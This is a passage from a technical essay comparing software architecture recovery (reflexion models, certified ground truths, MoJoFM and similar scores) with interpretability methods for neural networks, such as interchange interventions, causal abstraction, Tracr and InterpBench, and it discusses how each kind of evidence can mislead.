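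The engineer recomputed the model several times a day. An early version of the software took 40 minutes to do this for Excel, which would have been tedious, but Murphy and colleagues cut the time to about four minutes by storing each function's component after the first lookup. The engineer used the final map as a guide when extracting components from the code.

In his lecture, Notkin quotes the engineer as saying that the method "definitely confirmed suspicions about the structure of Excel" and helped to pinpoint the deviations. The method also made irrelevant parts easy to ignore. Many differences remained unexplained after four weeks, almost all of them in code that didn't matter for the task. The engineer estimated that reaching the same familiarity by other available means might have taken up to two years.

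That estimate is weak evidence for a time saving, because nobody did the same job without reflexion models. Someone with a decade at Microsoft may also have drawn a much better first sketch than a newcomer could. And four weeks of studying Excel's code would have taught the engineer a lot even without reflexion models, so this one case can't show how much the method helped. The 99% figure measures how much of the code the map covered, not whether the map put each function in the right component.

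The case is more convincing as evidence that the method is practical for a large program. It also shows how wrong an experienced engineer's sketch can be, although some of the 83 unexpected links may have come from errors in the map, which was written in a day.

### Swapping values inside a network

A reflexion model of a transformer would be nearly useless, because almost every possible link from an earlier unit to a later one exists. Researchers can instead change a value inside the running network and see whether the output changes as their proposed algorithm predicts.

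*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a general test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers write down an algorithm, choose a location in the network for each of its intermediate values, and perform interchange interventions, which copy the value at a chosen location from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base).

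Suppose the proposed algorithm for a network that adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, first calculates $a + b$ and then adds $c$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the chosen location holds $a + b$, copying its value from the source replaces 3 with 9. The network should then output $9 + 3 = 12$, because $c$ still comes from the base.

An output of 6 or 15 would refute the proposal for this location. An output of 12 doesn't establish it, though, because each number in the source is exactly 3 larger than in the base. Replacing any two of them adds 6. A source such as (2, 4, 7), where the differences are 1, 2 and 4, separates the possibilities:

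| What the location supplies to the rest of the network | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 7 |
| $b$ | 9 | 8 |
| $c$ | 9 | 10 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 9 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 11 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 13 |

Even with the better source, swapping the whole location would give the same outputs whether it held the sum of $a$ and $b$ or held them as two separate numbers and a later layer added all three. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find and swap part of the location.

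This ambiguity probably explains an odd result in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which tests proposals of this kind on a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. Algorithms that keep the numbers separate fitted the first four layers. In layers five to eleven, algorithms that had added two of the numbers fitted only partly, which suggests a gradual change rather than distinct steps. But the algorithm that adds all three at once fitted every layer perfectly, including the early ones where no addition seemed to have happened. Swapping all the information the network holds about the three numbers will produce the source's answer whether or not the network has added them yet.

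Researchers score partial success by interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate values, and each is swapped between runs on all 16 ordered pairs of these combinations, for 32 swaps in total. The network matches the algorithm on only 26 of them (81.25%), so it solves the task but not by the proposed steps.

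A high percentage can also be less impressive than it looks. If a task has only two possible answers, many swaps shouldn't change the answer, so a location with no influence on the output would pass those tests. The score should be compared with that location's score.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a harder task, deciding how two sentences relate, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". Their algorithm compared matching words and phrases and combined the results. A network based on BERT, an early language model, got 88% right and partly followed the algorithm under interventions. A simpler network got only 46% right and showed no sign of the algorithm. So the test can distinguish networks, at least when one is much better at the task.

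An intermediate value often shares its neurons with other values. Suppose one neuron holds $s + t$ and another holds $s - t$, where $s$ is the sum $a + b$ and $t$ is something unrelated. Swapping either neuron would disturb both quantities, but the average of the two neurons is $s$. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search, which looks for such combinations by learning a rotation of the activations that gathers the proposed value into a few numbers. Researchers can then swap those numbers and reverse the rotation before the network continues.

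### What each test can refute

A reflexion model can refute a claim that one component never uses another. The three calls from Printer to Parser are enough to do so, even if they run only when a number is too long for the screen and no user has ever entered one that long. An interchange intervention would miss such a link unless a test input triggered the calls.

But a link in the code may have no influence on the behaviour the engineer cares about. A call that passes on the whole expression and a call that only writes to a log file look the same in a reflexion model. An engineer could test the link by running the calculator on "2 + 3" and replacing the structure that the Parser passes to the Evaluator with the one from "10 * 4". If the Evaluator depends only on that structure, it should calculate 40. If it still calculates 5, it must be getting the numbers from somewhere else, despite the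 40 calls in the code.

| Claim | Reflexion model | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One part never uses another | A single link in the code refutes it | An unexpected effect refutes it, but the test inputs may not trigger one |
| One part uses another | A missing link counts against it, if the list and the map are complete | A swap with no effect counts against it for those inputs |
| A part supplies a particular value, such as $a + b$ | Cannot test it | A wrong output after a swap refutes it for the chosen location |

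Interchange interventions can reveal unexpected dependencies too. In the adder, the source input (1, 2, 9) has the same $a + b$ as the base, so copying that value should leave the output at 6. If the network outputs 12, the copied location also carries $c$. This extra dependency is similar to a divergence, except that the researcher has seen it change the output.

A pass means more when researchers test more pairs of inputs. A small adder that takes three digits has 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers could test every swap. They can test only a tiny fraction of the sentences that a language model might receive. A reflexion model covers every line of code that the extraction tool can read, but it provides much less information about each link.

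Both tests also depend on the engineer or researcher comparing the right things. Murphy and colleagues call their method syntactic because the software does not check what the arrows mean. It will compare a drawing of function calls with a list of include lines, even though the result will probably be meaningless.

### A map that can fit anything

An engineer can make a reflexion model look better by changing the map. Assigning the whole calculator to one component would remove every divergence. A less obvious trick would be to assign any function that the Printer calls to the Printer itself. A colleague could spot either trick by reading the map, whose short lines match file names to components. The corresponding map for a network is a learned mathematical function, which can be far harder to read.

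Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limits on this function, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
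- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The adder shows why the result holds. Suppose the network really adds $b$ and $c$ first, but a researcher proposes that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. Since every input has its own activations, a flexible enough map can recover the base input, (1, 2, 3), from its activations. It can then add $c = 3$ to the source's $a + b = 9$ and produce activations that make the network output 12, such as those for (4, 4, 4). The swap succeeds because the map does the proposed calculation, even though the network never calculates $a + b$.

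Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose one. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It also fitted small, fully trained models that can't do the task.

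On a simpler task, flexible maps hid evidence about where a network stores its intermediate values. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, so a researcher might have concluded that the values were no longer easy to find there. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

The objection has an older counterpart in philosophy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses the early view that a physical system performs a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in a way that preserves the transitions. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction was supposed to be stricter, because it also requires the effects of interventions to match. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that this added requirement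 isn't strict enough without a rule about which maps are acceptable.

### Limits on the map

One rule allows only rotations or other linear maps, which can combine activations by adding and scaling them but can't act as a lookup table. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task, as they should in a useful test. But the rule relies on networks storing information linearly, and there is evidence that some information isn't stored that way. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have been computing part of the answer themselves.

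*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) provides stronger evidence against relying on linear maps. It describes a network that correctly chooses "is" or "are" for singular and plural subjects, and a hypothetical extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

Suppose the gender neuron has the value −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". A second value is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural, and the network outputs "are" when this second value is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the network outputs "is" for both. Now suppose the map treats the sum of the two values as one feature. Copying this sum from "The woman" to "The man" raises it by 2. If the difference between the two values stays fixed, each must rise by 1, giving (0, 0.5).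 The network then switches to "are" because the intervention has joined two unrelated directions.

Sutter and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such parasite features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that passing interchange interventions is necessary but not sufficient for an algorithm to be a faithful account of a network.

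Another reply is to require that the map work on new kinds of input. The 2025 proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and Minder's team tested a map on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that the choice of acceptable maps is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Ordinary unseen sentences are too easy a test, because the flexible maps did well on them when the names were familiar, even in models with random weights. Researchers need to hold back something more systematic, such as all the sentences with certain names.

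Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it scores as well there as on the trained network, the score is weak evidence of what training produced. This check would have exposed the flexible maps in the Pythia experiment, but it wouldn't necessarily expose a parasite feature, which relies on directions that exist in the trained network.

A preference for simple explanations might also help. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the shortest explanation that meets a set standard of accuracy. Each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the matching part of the network does, so "a mathematical function" would be too vague. Choosing the shortest would favour "add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$" over a list of 1,000 answers. But it helps against flexible maps only if the map's length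 counts too, because otherwise the list could be hidden in the map. Length also depends on what the reader already knows, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that it has no universal measure.

So far, these limits reduce the problem without solving it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) introduces a measure for checking abstractions but notes that the measure alone can't rule out "gerrymandered" maps. It lists three partial remedies: using separate parts of the system for separate steps of the algorithm, penalising maps that ignore real influences, and intervening on several steps at once. For now, a high accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of map produced it and how that map did on new inputs and random networks. Even when a map passes these checks, several algorithms may still fit the system, which is a separate problem.

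### When people group the parts

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, show how features in a language model influence one another and the output for a single prompt. The raw graph is too large to read, so the researchers simplified it, partly by hand. They removed less important features, then grouped the remaining ones that seemed to play similar roles, calling each group a supernode.

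In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers grouped features related to Texas, others related to capitals, and others that promoted the answer "Austin". The simplified graph suggested that the model first worked out "Texas" and then used it to find "Austin", although it also showed a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas group with that of a California group from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

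This is close to an interchange intervention, and it supports the claim that the Texas features affect the answer in the expected way. It is weaker evidence for which features belong in the group. If one feature caused nearly all of the effect, swapping the whole group would still produce "Sacramento", so two researchers could choose different groups that both pass this test. They could learn more by swapping the features one at a time, or by asking several people to group the features in the same graph independently.

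Researchers also do the grouping after they have seen the graph. An engineer using a reflexion model draws the expected links first, so there is a record of what they got wrong, such as the 83 links in Excel that the engineer had not drawn. Researchers could do the same by writing down the groups and arrows they expect for a prompt before computing its graph.

### Fixing the vocabulary in advance

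Another way to limit a proposed design is to specify beforehand what kinds of parts and links it may contain. *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot software. ROS 2 is a framework for building such software from small programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. Each node's code defines what messages it can send and receive, but separate launch files determine which nodes run and how they connect.

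The researchers gave a language model an explicit blueprint of what a ROS 2 design may contain. Software first listed the nodes in the code, and a further step listed what each launch file starts. The language model then had to build its diagram from these lists and the blueprint's vocabulary, and a program checked that the result followed the rules. Unlike the drawing in a reflexion model, the blueprint doesn't predict which nodes communicate with each other, so a diagram could follow every rule and still contain a link that isn't in the code.

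The test system uses two robot arms to take apart toy-brick constructions. It has about 1,500 lines of Python and ten kinds of node. Briechle and colleagues compared the recovered diagrams with ones they had made by hand. The descriptions of individual nodes matched perfectly. The recovered diagram of the whole system had no errors and included 95% of what was in the handmade one.

This is a good result on a very small system, but it doesn't show how much the blueprint helped, because the researchers didn't run the language model without it on the same system. The system was also easy in the areas where the new method was meant to do better. An earlier version had struggled with launch files that start other launch files and with groups of nodes that have their own naming schemes. The brick-sorting system has one launch file and no such groups, and it starts each node only once.

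Briechle and colleagues plan to add evidence from the running system. Because ROS 2 nodes communicate by messages, an engineer could also test a recovered diagram with something like an interchange intervention. The diagram shows information about detected bricks reaching the node that decides which brick to pick up. The engineer could record that information while one construction is in front of the camera, then replay it, with the arms switched off, while another is in place. If the diagram is right and complete, the node should choose a brick from the first construction.

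## Obtaining a known answer to test methods on

Briechle and colleagues could score their recovered robot diagram as 95% complete because they had drawn the correct diagram by hand. Any such score needs ground truth, an answer that researchers accept as correct. An accurate design document would serve, but few large programs have one, so researchers usually have to recover a program's design by hand before they can test a method that does it automatically.

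### Recoverers and certifiers

The engineers who know a program best rarely have time to draw its design for someone else's experiment. Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2013), in *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures*, treat this as the main obstacle and split the work between two roles. A recoverer does most of it, and a certifier, who is an architect or engineer of the system, checks the result. In slides that apply the procedure to Hadoop, Garcia, Krka and colleagues list eight steps:

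1. Gather principles about the program and its field.
2. Choose an automatic recovery method.
3. Extract the information about the code that the method needs.
4. Run the method to get a draft.
5. Correct the draft using the principles.
6. Identify the utility components.
7. Give the result to the certifier.
8. Make the changes that the certifier suggests.

An outsider can learn the principles without taking up the certifier's time. For the online shop, a principle about the field might be that shops usually keep payment separate from the product catalogue. A principle about this program might be that its programmers put all the gift card code, including the code that charges the cards, in one component. The recoverer would move files to fit these principles before the certifier saw anything.

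The 2013 paper covers four open-source systems, whose engineers took part in a "limited but critical fashion". Lutellier and colleagues report that the method took an average of 107 hours per system, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. Their average covers seven systems, apparently including some that the 2013 paper doesn't. The seven range from 70,000 to 280,000 lines, which is small by industrial standards.

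Certification differed between programs. Bash's only maintainer, who had also written a book chapter on its idealised architecture, certified its ground truth. ITK's developers had extracted its design when they reorganised the code in 2013, and a lead developer confirmed that it was still correct for the version that Lutellier and colleagues tested. ArchStudio's main architect corrected inconsistencies and missing files in its first ground truth, but earlier studies had already scored methods against the flawed version.

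### Two years on Chromium

Chromium has about 10 million lines of code, more than 35 times as many as the largest system included in the 107-hour average. Lutellier and colleagues first ran the clustering algorithm ACDC and showed the result to a Chromium developer. The developer said that most of the clusters made no sense and suggested starting from the project's existing division into modules.

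The modules are groups of files that Chromium's developers define in its build files, which contain the instructions for assembling the program. Lutellier and colleagues looked up each file's module and found which folders each module occupied. They treated a module as a submodule of another if all its files were inside the other's folder. In the online shop, a tax module in `shop/checkout/tax` would be a submodule of a checkout module in `shop/checkout`. A logging module with files in both `shop/checkout/log` and `admin/log` would not be, because some of its files are outside `shop/checkout`.

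This draft needed a lot of correction. For example, it put the modules `webkit_gpu` and `content_gpu` in different clusters because they were in separate folders, although both help to display content with the graphics processor. The researchers spent hundreds of hours reading the code to find and fix such mistakes. They then sent the developers a list of the clusters and a diagram of how the clusters interacted, and revised both over several rounds.

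They also met one developer in person several times. The developer first checked whether the names of the clusters made sense, then went through the files in each one. Whenever the developer disagreed with the draft, the researchers checked whether the cause was a mistake in their method or a bug in Chromium's module definitions. After two years of meetings and emails, one of Chromium's main developers certified the design.

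If the developer's opinion can reveal a bug in the module definitions, the certified answer partly reflects how the developer thinks Chromium should be divided, as well as how it is divided. An automatic method that reads only the code could therefore score lower for reporting the actual division.

### How a certified answer can mislead

Link and colleagues warn that the method used for the draft affects the final answer, which can give that method an advantage in later tests. Lutellier and colleagues argue that the draft method doesn't affect the final answer, partly because people check the answer so thoroughly, and say that the 2013 work found the same.

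The Chromium case doesn't strongly support the claim that the starting draft makes no difference. If that were true, the researchers could have corrected ACDC's clusters, but they replaced them with a draft based on Chromium's modules. When they later gave k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, those modules to group instead of single files, its MoJoFM score rose from 42% to 78%. That could mean that the modules reflect Chromium's real design, or that much of the module-based draft survived the corrections. To find out, two teams would have to correct different drafts of the same program's architecture and compare the results.

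Certifiers can correct only what they notice. When reviewing a draft, they will probably spot a graphics file in the networking cluster, but they may not think of a completely different way to divide the program. Garcia and colleagues' procedure probably makes this worse, because it saves certifiers time by giving them a nearly finished draft.

Another risk is that the one developer who certifies a design may not represent the others. Lutellier and colleagues point out that developers of a large program often can't know all of it, and that many teams work independently on different parts of Chromium. In Robillard and colleagues' study of much smaller programs, different people's lists of the code behind a feature agreed by only 34% on average. A second Chromium developer might have certified a noticeably different design. The risk is smaller for Bash, because its certifier is the only maintainer.

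The certified Chromium design had modules nested inside other modules. Most recovery methods produce a flat list of clusters, so the researchers merged each module with its submodules before scoring. In the online shop, this would put the tax code in the same cluster as the rest of the checkout, and a method that correctly found a separate tax component would lose points.

Flattening forces researchers to choose a level of detail, and different choices give very different answers. Medvidović's *Stemming Architectural Decay in Software Systems* lists two ground truths for the same version of the Linux kernel, one with 7 components and one with 120. The browser Mozilla has one with 10 and one with 233. Bash's ground truth had 25 components for an old version and 14 for a newer one, although the code had grown by more than half. Bash's design may have become simpler, or the people who recovered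 it may have worked at different levels of detail.

These answers also cover only one kind of architecture. Link and colleagues note that comparing clusters does not help test a method that recovers something else, such as which machines run which parts of a system.

Researchers reuse ground truth because it takes so much work to produce. To test SemRef, Zhang and colleagues tried to collect every labelled project and found nine. Six of them, including the same versions of Chromium and Bash, had already appeared in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 tests of SARIF. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but a mistake in a reused ground truth affects every study that relies on it.

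### Circuits that people worked out by hand

A trained network has no equivalent of Bash's maintainer. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Researchers use several substitutes.

One way to obtain a known answer is to use a circuit that people have worked out. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification, a name-completion task. Given "When Ann and Bob left the shop, Bob gave a coin to", a language model should continue with "Ann", the person who receives the coin. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this in GPT-2 small that uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "Bob" appears twice, others use that information to steer attention away from "Bob", and a last group copies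 the remaining name to the output.

To test an automatic method, researchers can run it on the same task and see how many of these heads it finds. GPT-2 small is a real language model, so the test is more realistic than one on an artificial network. But the 26 heads are those that one team found with a particular set of experiments. If an automatic method identifies a 27th head, researchers can't tell from the published circuit whether the method is wrong or the team missed that head.

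The test is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues identified heads by changing values inside the network and watching the output, which is also how ACDC (circuits) works. If such experiments tend to overlook something, such as a head that matters only when another one fails, the reference and the method may both omit it. The method would then score well because of the shared mistake. Clustering methods have the same advantage when they are tested against a design that began as a draft they produced.

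Using a well-known circuit also causes a problem when the method being tested is itself a language model, because the model might repeat the published explanation without examining the network. Khan and colleagues left indirect object identification out of their benchmark for this reason.

Formal proof might eventually provide something closer to certification. Tan and colleagues describe work that uses software to find circuits and prove that they agree with the network across a continuous range of inputs and have no unnecessary parts. So far this works only on small models, and it doesn't show that a circuit is the only correct one, because another circuit could have the same guarantees.

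### Compiling a program into a network

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about which algorithm a network implements by starting with the algorithm. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, into transformer weights. The program that produced the weights is available, so researchers can check a recovery method's output against it.

For the network that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the RASP program can mark each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, so "c", "x", "a" becomes 0, 1, 0. It then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr sets the weights of an MLP block to do the marking and the weights of an attention head to do the averaging. The MLP block and the attention head form the circuit.

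Once someone has written the program, compiling it into a network usually takes little work, and the known answer would be wrong only if the compiler had a bug. TracrBench later added many more such programs, along with their compiled networks.

The main objection is that compiled networks don't look like trained ones. Khan and colleagues describe the distribution of compiled networks' weights as unrealistic, and the hand-designed Breakout network differed from its trained counterpart in a similar way. A recovery method could succeed on such networks by exploiting their tidiness and then fail on a language model.

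A person also wrote each program, so its algorithm consists of steps that make sense to people. Testing on compiled networks can show whether a method finds such an algorithm when there is one, but not how the method behaves on a network that has learned a mixture of rough heuristics.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench, created by Gupta and colleagues, is an attempt to get more natural weights without losing the known answer. It uses a compiled network as a teacher. The procedure is called strict interchange intervention training, and it builds on the approach in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which uses interchange interventions to train a network as well as to test one. In outline, the steps are:

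1. Write a RASP program and compile it with Tracr. The compiled network contains the correct circuit.
2. Create a new transformer with random weights, and decide which of its heads and blocks should play the role of each part of that circuit.
3. Train the new network to give the same answers as the program.
4. During training, copy the value of a part from one run to another in both networks, and adjust the new network's weights so that its output changes in the same way as the compiled network's.
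5. Also copy the values of parts that should have no role, and penalise the new network if its output changes.

Steps 3 to 5 happen together. In the program that counts "x", suppose the base input is "c", "x", "a" and the source input is "x", "x", "a". The correct marks for the source are 1, 1, 0. Replacing the base's marks with these changes the averages to 1, 1, 2/3. The new network should therefore output 1, 1, 2/3 when researchers copy the value of the MLP block that is supposed to do the marking from the source run into the base run. Copying the value of an unused attention head should leave the output at 0, 1/2, 1/3.

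Without the fourth step, the network could learn to give the right answers in some other way. Without the fifth, it could follow the circuit but also use other parts of the network, so the known circuit would be incomplete. According to Khan and colleagues, the finished networks have weights and activations close to those of naturally trained transformers.

InterpBench has 86 cases. Researchers built 84 of them from RASP programs, and the other two are versions of indirect object identification implemented directly as transformers. The circuits are tiny. The 84 that Khan and colleagues used have 1.94 components on average and at most 10.

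Many of the cases also share a circuit. Tan and colleagues kept 35 of the 84 cases when they prepared them for training a method that learns from known circuits. They removed one because the released network was defective, and 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight cases that they kept. The duplicates are mainly a problem for tests of whether a method can find the right parts. They are still useful for tests of explanations, like Khan and colleagues', because two programs can use the same parts for different purposes.

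Tan and colleagues also tried to add new cases. They took 30 candidate programs from TracrBench, trained networks to follow them, and checked whether each network gave the program's answers on new inputs. Twenty-one failed this check and one program didn't compile within the time limit, which left eight usable cases.

Leaving out networks that fail the check keeps those that never learned their programs out of the benchmark, but it may also make the benchmark easier. If networks fail more often on complicated programs, the remaining cases will mostly have simple circuits. The check covers only the network's answers, so a network could pass without following the intended circuit exactly. It would be worth repeating the swaps on new inputs too.

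InterpBench's training may favour certain methods. It trains networks so that swapping values in the right parts changes the output and swapping them elsewhere doesn't, and ACDC (circuits) tests for much the same thing. The penalty in the fifth step also discourages the backups that often compensate for an ablated part in naturally trained networks. A method that handles backups badly could therefore do well on InterpBench and poorly on GPT-2.

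### Scoring without a known circuit

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), by Mueller and colleagues, scores a proposed circuit with two measures based on its faithfulness to the whole network. This kind of test doesn't require knowing the correct circuit, so researchers can use it on large, naturally trained models.

The reference for measuring a circuit's faithfulness is easy to obtain because it is the network's own output. Software researchers use modularity scores such as TurboMQ for a similar reason, as they can calculate them without ground truth. But a good faithfulness score shows only that the circuit reproduces the network's output, and two quite different circuits might both do that. Both kinds of score can also be maximised trivially. A single cluster maximises normalised TurboMQ, and a circuit that contains the whole network is perfectly faithful, so the size of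 the circuit has to count as well.

| Reference | Cost | Realism | Certainty of the answer | Circularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified software design | 107 hours on average for medium-sized programs, two years for Chromium | Real programs, but few of them and often old versions | An expert's judgment | The draft may favour the method that produced it |
| Circuit worked out by hand | A research project for each behaviour | A real language model | Supported by experiments, but possibly incomplete | Tested methods use similar experiments, and language models may remember the answer |
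| Compiled transformer (Tracr) | Writing a program and compiling it | Low, with artificial weights and steps designed by people | Almost complete | Little, though methods can exploit the artificial weights |
| InterpBench | A training run for each case, which often fails | More natural weights, but small networks and steps designed by people | High if the training worked | Training uses the same kind of swap as many of the tested methods |
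| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | Running each proposed circuit | Real language models | Exact for the output, but no known circuit | Some methods search for almost the same thing that the score measures |

A method that does well on only one of these references may just suit that reference. Doing well on both InterpBench and a circuit worked out by hand is better evidence, because InterpBench has a reliable answer and the hand-derived circuit comes from a real model. But both references rely on swapping values, so they could still miss the same errors.

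### Independent recoverers and published disagreements

Lutellier and colleagues describe a safeguard that they didn't use. Different people could recover the architecture of the same program and get feedback from different developers, which would produce several ground truths.

Interpretability researchers could do the same with circuits by having two teams study the same behaviour in the same network without seeing each other's work, preferably starting from draft circuits produced by different methods. The parts that both teams found would make a safer reference than either circuit alone. If the overlap were as low as in Robillard and colleagues' study, a method shouldn't lose many points for disagreeing with one of the teams.

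Some interpretability work already measures agreement at a later stage. To check the language models that graded their explanations, Khan and colleagues had two people separately grade 68 descriptions of components. Their agreement was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared the descriptions with a known answer, which is much easier than working out a circuit from scratch.

It would also help if researchers published the disagreements behind an answer. Lutellier's team shares the final groupings and diagrams for all five programs on Purdue University's web page *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies*. A published log of the two years of corrections to Chromium could also show which clusters the developer accepted at once, which took several rounds, and where the developer disagreed with the module definitions. Researchers could then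 count disputed files separately when scoring a method.

A similar record for a circuit would list the heads that people argued about and the experiments supporting each side. Tan and colleagues' count of failed networks is also useful, because it shows how selective the new cases are. References also need version numbers and a way to report errors, as the missing files in ArchStudio's design and the defective InterpBench network show.

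Disputes about a network should be easier to resolve than disputes about a program. Two developers who disagree about which cluster `webkit_gpu` belongs in may have different ideas of what a component is, and they can't settle that by running Chromium. If two teams disagree about whether an attention head detects repeated names, they can agree on a set of sentences, swap the head's value between those sentences, and see whether the network's output changes as either team predicted.

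## Scoring a recovered design or circuit

A recovered design can differ from a certified one in many ways, and researchers usually reduce the differences to a single number. The measure they choose can change which recovery method scores best. Some common measures also give respectable scores to designs that are no better than random groupings.

### Measures of similarity between designs

Suppose a program has six files. The certified design has two clusters, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and a recovery method returns three clusters: {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}.

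*An effectiveness measure for software clustering algorithms* (Wen and Tzerpos, 2004) introduced MoJoFM, which scores a design by how many changes would turn it into the certified one. It is now the most common measure. Each change either moves one file to another cluster or joins two clusters. In the example, two changes are enough. Moving file 3 into {1,2} leaves file 4 alone in its cluster, and a join then merges {4} with {5,6}.

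MoJoFM compares this number with the worst case for the same certified design:

$$\text{MoJoFM}(A) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mno}(A,B)}{\max_{C}\,\text{mno}(C,B)}\right) \times 100\%$$

Here $A$ is the recovered design, $B$ is the certified one, $\text{mno}$ is the minimum number of operations, and $C$ stands for every possible grouping of the files. The worst case in the example is four operations, such as the four joins needed by a design with every file in its own cluster. The recovered design needs two operations, so it scores $1 - 2/4$, or 50%.

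The measure a2a (architecture-to-architecture) also counts adding and removing files and clusters, so it can compare designs that don't cover the same files. It divides the number of changes, $\text{mto}$, by the number of operations needed to build both designs from nothing:

$$\text{a2a}(A,B) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mto}(A,B)}{\text{aco}(A)+\text{aco}(B)}\right) \times 100\%$$

Building a design means creating each cluster, adding each file and moving each file into place. That takes $3 + 6 + 6 = 15$ operations for the recovered design and $2 + 6 + 6 = 14$ for the certified one. Turning the recovered design into the certified one takes three operations, two to move files 3 and 4 and one to remove the cluster they leave empty. The a2a score is $1 - 3/(15 + 14)$, or about 90%.

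Cluster coverage compares one pair of clusters at a time. The match between two clusters is the number of files they share, divided by the size of the larger one:

$$\text{c2c}(c_i, c_j) = \frac{|c_i \cap c_j|}{\max(|c_i|, |c_j|)}$$

To calculate coverage, researchers choose a threshold, count the recovered clusters that match a certified cluster by more than that threshold, and divide by the number of certified clusters. In the example, {1,2} matches {1,2,3} by 67%, and {5,6} matches {4,5,6} by the same amount. Coverage is therefore 100% with a threshold of 50%, but 0% with one of 70%.

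Zhang and colleagues added the adjusted Rand index when they tested their recovery method SARIF. This index counts pairs of files that share a cluster in both designs, then corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{shared pairs} - \text{expected pairs}}{\text{maximum pairs} - \text{expected pairs}}$$

Both designs in the example group 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, so they share two pairs. Random clusters of the same sizes would share 1.2 on average. The maximum in the formula is 4.5, the average of the 3 pairs in the recovered design and the 6 in the certified one. The index is therefore $(2 - 1.2)/(4.5 - 1.2)$, or about 24%.

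| Recovered design | MoJoFM | a2a | Coverage (50% threshold) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6} | 75% | 93% | 100% | 71% |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} | 50% | 90% | 100% | 24% |
| All six files together | 25% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Every file alone | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The last two designs score 85% and 75% on a2a, though anyone could produce them without reading the code. The scores are high because a2a compares the number of operations needed to turn one design into the other with the number needed to build both from nothing. The second number is so large that even a bad design scores well.

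### Why many small clusters score well on MoJoFM

MoJoFM counts joining two clusters as one operation, however many files are affected, but it has no operation for splitting a cluster, so files have to be moved out one at a time. York University's *Evaluating Software Clustering* (2007) explains that this is deliberate, because there is only one way to join two clusters but a huge number of ways to split one, and because a design that needs only joins is merely more detailed than required.

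The effect is large in a bigger program. Suppose the certified design has two clusters of 100 files, so the worst case is 198 operations. A method that splits each cluster into ten clusters of 10 files needs 18 joins and scores 91%. A method that puts all 200 files in one cluster needs 100 moves and scores 49%. Neither method found the two components, and a maintainer might not consider the 20 fragments nearly right, despite the 91% score.

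Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with nine clearly separate groups. They used k-means to divide the data into between 1 and 30 clusters. Every result with more than nine clusters scored close to 100% on MoJoFM.

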